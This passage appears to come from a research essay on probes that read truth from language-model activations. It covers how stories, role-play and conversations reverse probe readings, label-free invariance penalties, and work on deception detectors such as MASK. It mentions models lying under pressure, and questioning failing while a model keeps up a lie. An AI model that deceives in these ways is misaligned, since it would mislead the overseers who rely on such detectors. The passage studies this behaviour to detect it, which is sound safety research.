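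The study suggests that a model may store facts about these fictional worlds close to facts about the real world, because the fictional worlds are consistent and training data describes them at length. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that probes for empirical truth also classify well-known facts from fiction as true. A probe that uses one direction for both kinds of fact should do worst where fiction and reality disagree.

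Fame is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the character from *Black Panther* scored 0.985 on Llama. Some of the questions may also be less clear than others. When the wizard is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal, a reader may wonder whether the question is about the story or the real world, where winged horses don't exist. The flat-earther's questions rarely have this problem. Still, the invariance condition is meant to exclude features such as "true in this story", and the best available probe is least reliable on cases like the wizard's.

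### Why one probe reverses and the other holds

Both studies added instructed falsehoods to the training data, but Lampinen and colleagues' probe gave reversed readings on the topic of a conversation, while the newer probe's readings mostly didn't depend on the character. The model can't explain this difference, because both studies used Gemma 3 27B. The newer probe was weaker on Gemma than on Llama, but its scores of 0.945 under separate prompts and 0.900 under a shared one were far from a reversal. Llama is more than twice as large as Gemma, so greater size alone doesn't make a model's readings less stable.

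Context length is a more obvious candidate. The personas take up only one sentence and a single question, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* lists as a limitation because models tend to drift into strange characters over long conversations. Length can harm a probe. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on two models with 8 billion parameters, using statements or short chats that ended in a true or false claim. The probes worked on other short chats but did badly when the chat continued after the claim. Ending every chat with a fixed phrase that asked the model to look for lies recovered much of the lost performance, and even a phrase about counting letters helped somewhat.

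But that failure arises when the probe reads the activations some distance after the claim. In the two studies from 2026, the probe reads them at the answer or immediately after it. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the readings for general facts also held at the end of the same conversations that reversed the readings for topic questions, so length alone did not destroy the signal. In the scripted argument, the readings changed from one message to the next, when the length had hardly changed.

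The statements also differ, because the persona study kept only facts that the assistant reliably gets right, whereas Gemma answered 86.4% of the consciousness questions and 77.8% of the chakras questions correctly before any conversation had begun. A context can probably overturn a weakly represented fact more easily than a strongly represented one, such as the shape of the Earth. In "Do you experience qualia?", "you" may also refer to whichever character is speaking. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is true of the character while "no" may be true of the model, so the question means something different in each framing. This explains part of the result on consciousness, but it is less convincing for the chakras conversation, which the researchers included because its answers should be less ambiguous.

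The difference in framing is probably the most important, because a conversation contains claims about the topic, while these persona prompts, by rule, contain nothing about the facts in question. Before the chakras questions, the assistant has spent several messages asserting things about chakras in its own voice. Schouten and colleagues had already found that earlier assertions change a probe's reading of later statements, even when the assertions are described as incorrect in the text. The historical personas of Sturgeon and colleagues changed readings only slightly, which fits the same pattern, at least for their one-line prompts.

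Claims alone are not enough, however. The story about the Sun is full of them but changed very little. The prompt about Nora states her false belief, yet the newer probe still scored 0.999 on that test on Gemma 3. In both cases the text marks the claim as somebody else's or as fiction. The deciding factor may be whether the assistant has already asserted the claim as itself. One could test this by letting the flat-earther argue with the user for ten messages before asking about the Earth.

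The two probes may also have found different directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying together and found five mutually perpendicular directions that each remained accurate on all of them. Directions that agree across the training data may therefore disagree in a new framing. Jayabahu reports a case in Llama-3.1-8B where two probes were both perfect on held-out ally examples under the same prompt, but on the same rival examples one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

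Training on labels can even select a direction whose truth reading reverses between framings. Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted the true ones as lies because they defied the user's expectation. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on this set. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on both this set and plain facts, so it had to rank truths above falsehoods for plain facts and below them after the instruction. An invariance penalty would penalize that probe, which is an advantage over simply training on more kinds of data.

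A direction that gives the same truth reading in two framings may still be tied to the task. Jayabahu took probes trained on both ally and rival examples in which the prompt stated the secret bit, and applied them unchanged to examples in which the model had to infer it. On one model their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. That model lied in only 23.5% of the new rival examples, so the two tasks differed in more than whether the prompt stated the bit.

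Since both studies used Gemma 3 27B, the most informative next experiment would be to run the newer probe on the chakras conversation and Lampinen and colleagues' probe on the 15 personas. If the newer probe also reversed on chakras, the conversation would be the cause. If it didn't reverse, the choice of training data and reading position would matter more than the results on opposite day suggest.

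## Whether framings and statements can be chosen without labels

Both of those probes were trained on statements that people had labeled true or false. The invariance penalty doesn't need these labels, but someone still has to write the framings and choose the statements, and these choices can introduce the same information a label would.

### Labels on statements and labels on contexts

A statement label records whether the statement is true, and a context label records what kind of text surrounds it, such as a novel. The full penalty uses neither kind of label. It requires only a record of which texts contain the same question, and swapping the names "plain" and "story" would not change its value. The restricted penalty exempts contexts that provide evidence, so it needs context labels.

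One reason to count context labels as supervision is that they carry information the data may lack. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* for classifiers trained on labelled examples from several environments. The classifier should use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If nobody records which environment each example came from, the data cannot in general identify those features.

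Their illustration uses handwritten digits in two colours. In the first version, a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time in both environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second version, colour matches 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are mixed in equal parts, each combination of shape, colour and label occurs as often in one version as in the other, even though the stable feature is shape in the first version and colour in the second.

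*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a way to guess the environments. It divides the examples into groups so that a reference model violates the stability requirement as badly as possible, then trains a new model to be stable across those groups. Lin and colleagues tested this method on two versions of a task, in a new environment where the unstable feature usually indicated the wrong answer. Its accuracy was 67.2% on the first version and 17.8% on the second, compared with 66.4% and 84.7% for a method that was given the environments. Guessing works if the reference model relies on the unstable feature, but we can't tell from the data whether it does.

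The theorem doesn't apply directly to the invariance penalty, where the contexts are known but the answers are not. It is still a reason not to mix fiction and fact and hope to recover the framings afterwards.

The counterargument is that a context label never indicates which answer is right. In the toy example with four statements, requiring agreement between framings left 16 labelings, which included every possible way of answering the four plain questions. An annotator who believes that people use only 10% of their brains can therefore mark a page as fiction without passing the mistake on to the probe. CCS already depends on comparable knowledge, since whoever builds a contrast pair knows that "Yes" and "No" are opposite answers. Context labels may also take very little effort to collect. Lin and colleagues show that easily obtained information, such as the date of a measurement or the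 location of a satellite image, can sometimes replace a record of the environments. For texts, a publisher's category might serve the same purpose.

On balance, context labels are supervision about texts but not about truth, so it is fair to say that a method using only these works without truth labels. This is harder to defend if someone also picks out the statements whose answers a story changes. Knowing that the wizard story changes the answer to "Can spells lift objects?" requires knowing that spells can't lift objects in the real world, which is a truth label.

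### A story that changes 10 statements out of 100

There is a strong temptation to pick out the statements whose truth a story changes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a story changes the truth of only 10 statements out of 100, since stories import most real-world facts. The reading of a confident probe for truth in the story changes by 1 on each of those 10 statements and by 0 on the rest. A probe for real-world truth becomes less certain in fiction, so its reading changes by 0.35 on every statement, from 1 to 0.65 or from 0 to 0.35. The table gives the mean squared change, which is what the penalty measures.

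| Probe | All 100 statements | The 10 changed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the story | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| World truth, drifting by 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |

Over all 100 statements, the penalty prefers the wrong probe. On the 10 changed statements alone, the preference reverses by a wide margin.

If the story changes a share $s$ of the statements and world truth drifts by $d$, the penalty favors world truth when $s > d^2$. A drift of 0.35 requires a share above 12.25%, so the selection can be quite rough. Dropping 19 of the 90 unaffected statements would be enough, since the 10 affected statements would then be 12.3% of the remaining 81.

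The CCS loss terms are still lower for the more confident probe. If the outputs in each pair sum to one, the drift also adds 0.1225 per statement to world truth's confidence loss. When the penalty applies only to the 10 changed statements, world truth therefore has the lower total loss only if the weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. It has the higher total loss at every weight when the penalty applies to all 100 statements.

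Selection can also leave the statements unbalanced. Stories mostly make false things true, such as magic and talking animals, so all 10 changed statements may be false in the real world. If someone normalises the activations over those 10 alone, separately in each framing, subtracting the average removes both real-world truth and truth in the story, because each is the same for all 10 statements. The penalty is then zero for both probes. Calculating the averages over all 100 statements first avoids this. So does adding the negation of each selected statement, which doesn't require knowing which of the two is true. More generally, Canavan and colleagues found that none of the techniques they tested was reliable on unbalanced training sets.

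### Selecting statements by changed answers

One way to find the 10 statements without knowing which are true is to ask the model each question both plainly and inside the story, then keep the questions where its stated answer changes.

Random selection errors do little harm. Suppose the selection catches 8 of the 10 changed statements and also picks up 9 of the other 90 by accident. The probe for truth in the story then has a mean squared change of 8/17, or about 0.47, still far above 0.1225. The chakras conversation of Lampinen and colleagues suggests that the method could find the right questions in practice. Gemma's score on the chakras questions fell from 77.8% to zero, so its answer changed on at least 77.8% of them, while its accuracy on general facts fell by only four points.

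The systematic errors are more serious. Suppose the model represents the correct answer to a question internally but repeats a misconception when asked plainly. If a story makes the misconception true, the model gives the same answer in both framings, so the selection drops the question even though what is true in the story differs from what is true in the world. Label-free methods exist largely to deal with cases like this.

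The selection can also fail if the model answers about the real world, which may happen when the question comes after the story has ended, as it did with the two stories of Lampinen and colleagues. A character in the story could ask the question instead, but the researcher would then need to check that the model was answering as part of the story.

A changed answer may also be right, as it is after the news report about Tower Bridge. Selecting questions whose answers changed would pick out exactly those on which the context was informative. The selection is therefore safe only among contexts that provide no evidence, and identifying those contexts again requires labels.

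One could instead use the probe's readings rather than the model's answers. For each candidate probe, one would average the squared change in its reading over the 10 statements where the reading changes most. In the example, this gives 1.0 for truth in the story and 0.1225 for world truth, and it would catch the misconception that spoken answers miss. But it assumes that the unwanted feature changes more than the wanted one. Lin and colleagues find the same assumption in some methods for guessing environments. A world-truth probe that reversed on 10 ambiguous questions would score as badly as the probe for truth in the story.

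### Which end of the probe means "true"

The penalty doesn't determine which end of a probe's direction means "true". The joined-statement test of Burns and colleagues, which works with either "and" or "or", could determine this in principle, but only if the model can evaluate the combined statements.

A few easy labels would be a simpler way to choose which end of a probe means "true". If the probe separates true statements from false ones 80% of the time, a single statement with a known answer identifies the right end with probability 0.8, and a majority of five does so with probability 0.94. The statements can be as easy as "Paris is in France", so supervisors don't need to match the model's knowledge for this step. Mallen and colleagues also used labels to choose the end, and they cite earlier work in which some probes with random weights scored well once someone had chosen the better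 end. Evaluations should therefore fix the end before looking at the test results.

With several framings, the same end of a feature must mean "true" in all of them. If someone chose the end separately for each framing, a feature that reverses truth in the role-play would appear stable, and the penalty would no longer exclude it.

### Which framings to include

The penalty does not remove a view that stays the same in every chosen framing, so adding framings helps only if they differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) notes the same requirement for classifiers trained with labels, where data from several environments can identify what is stable only if the environments are diverse enough. The paper adds that finding a stable feature may take too much computation even when the data do identify it.

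Adding a second wizard story with the same magic to the training set helps little, since any feature that agrees between the plain question and the first story will probably agree in the second. A role-play conversation may help much more, since Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations changed the readings far more than stories did. Training only on finished stories could therefore penalize a probe only slightly even if its readings would reverse in conversation. Researchers can check for this without truth labels by counting how many of the model's answers change in each new framing, although a framing that changes many answers may also contain evidence relevant to them.

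Some properties that can be mistaken for truth, such as plausibility, don't depend on the framing. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt first gives examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims are either common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to tell the two apart.

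The claim about Mercury probably sounds just as unlikely in a wizard story as in a plain question. If so, a feature that tracks what sounds true would receive almost no penalty in either the full or the restricted version. Surprising truths and misconceptions can distinguish it from a feature that tracks truth, but choosing them requires someone to know both how a claim sounds and whether it is true. People can do this for facts about Mercury but not for questions beyond human knowledge. The results also suggest that researchers would have to repeat this check for each model, since even one model can behave differently at different stages of training.

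### Contexts of uncertain status

The restricted penalty depends on how the model treats a context, which may differ from what the context's author intended. People may therefore be less able to tell fiction from fact than the argument has so far assumed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) found signs of such a mismatch in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach under the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President, as a short story might.

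The researchers asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see each MASK system prompt in real use, and asked the same about system prompts that developers had written for real applications. All the models except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones. The question may have drawn attention to the artificial setting, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would send each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

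This suggests that models may treat many test scenarios as fiction. It doesn't show that they do so while answering, because they may assess how realistic a scenario is only when asked. The exception matters because both studies of probes trained across framings used Gemma 3 27B. Gemma might treat a context as real when Gemini treats it as a writing exercise, so context labels may not carry over from one model to another.

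The opposite mismatch also occurs. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and then wrote: "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini usually did not go back to identifying itself as Gemini, although it almost always did when it received the same message after a MASK scenario. It also dropped the role when the prompt had asked it to pretend to be Qwen. The researchers conclude from this behaviour that stating it was Qwen probably changed what the model believed about itself, but they did not examine its activations.

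Suppose a researcher classifies the Qwen prompt as role-play and includes the question "Did Google train you?" A world-truth feature might read 1 without the prompt and 0 with it, because the model treats the prompt as evidence. The restricted penalty would then add $\lambda$ to the loss, even though the feature correctly tracks what the model represents as true. If the researcher instead classifies the prompt as evidence, the penalty is zero.

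One could classify contexts without human labels by following each one with the request to stop role-playing and then asking the question again. The context counts as pretence for that question if the model returns to its plain answer, and as evidence if it keeps the new answer, as it should after a news report. This relies on the model answering honestly after the request. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may be unreliable when a model is maintaining a lie, which is when a truth probe would be most useful.

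A label-free method might also sort the contexts by itself, but the result would depend on which distinction is most prominent to the model. The method of Wen and colleagues could not discover their preference for poems about the sun, and another method might likewise sort texts by style when the researcher wants them sorted by whether they provide evidence.

### The cost of each kind of label

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the effort needed to label contexts and to label truth. Labelling contexts may not take fewer labels. For 1,000 questions in three framings, three context labels are enough if each framing has the same status for every question. But a framing's status can depend on the question, and labelling every combination would then take 3,000 context labels, compared with 1,000 truth labels.

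The advantage is that people can often provide context labels when they can't provide truth labels. A reader can recognise a story about a physicist without being able to check the physics. Paying more annotators does not help if no annotator understands the problem, but novels need not become harder to recognise as the model's knowledge grows. This advantage shrinks for technical texts. Deciding whether a report of a new chemical reaction is evidence or fiction may require the same expertise as deciding whether the reaction works.

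The nearest experimental comparison is between easy and hard truth labels. Mallen and colleagues ran this comparison on their models that err in Bob's contexts, counting the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. They measured how much of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers each probe closed. All the probes in the table were tested on hard questions in Bob's contexts.

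| Method | Trained on easy questions in truthful contexts | Trained on all questions in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Principal-component method | 54% | 36% |

A probe trained only on labelled answers to easy questions did best. The label-free methods did worse when they trained on the hard questions, even though being able to do so is supposed to be their advantage. Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods did not benefit directly from working without labels.

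The wording of the prompts also mattered. In a separate comparison on Mistral 7B, the principal-component method trained on all questions closed 35% of the gap with a single prompt format. It closed none of the gap with a mixture of formats, but closed 67% when every prompt in the mixture ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. Researchers can add that question without truth labels, though doing so shows the model which kind of answer they want.

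Easy labels can also help choose among label-free probes. In these experiments, CCS probes that did better on easy questions in truthful contexts tended to do better on hard questions in Bob's contexts. This may not hold in longer contexts, since many of the CCS probes that Lampinen and colleagues selected for their accuracy on plain questions fell below chance after a conversation. Canavan and colleagues found that combining label-free methods with training on easy labels only partly fixed the failures they studied.

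The models of Mallen and colleagues would be a good test of the invariance penalty. The label-free probes trained on all questions were given both truthful and untruthful contexts, but their loss did not require a question to get the same reading in both. Adding that requirement would only involve pairing the Alice and Bob versions of each question. The questions on which the model's answer changed between the two versions would show which ones Bob gets wrong.
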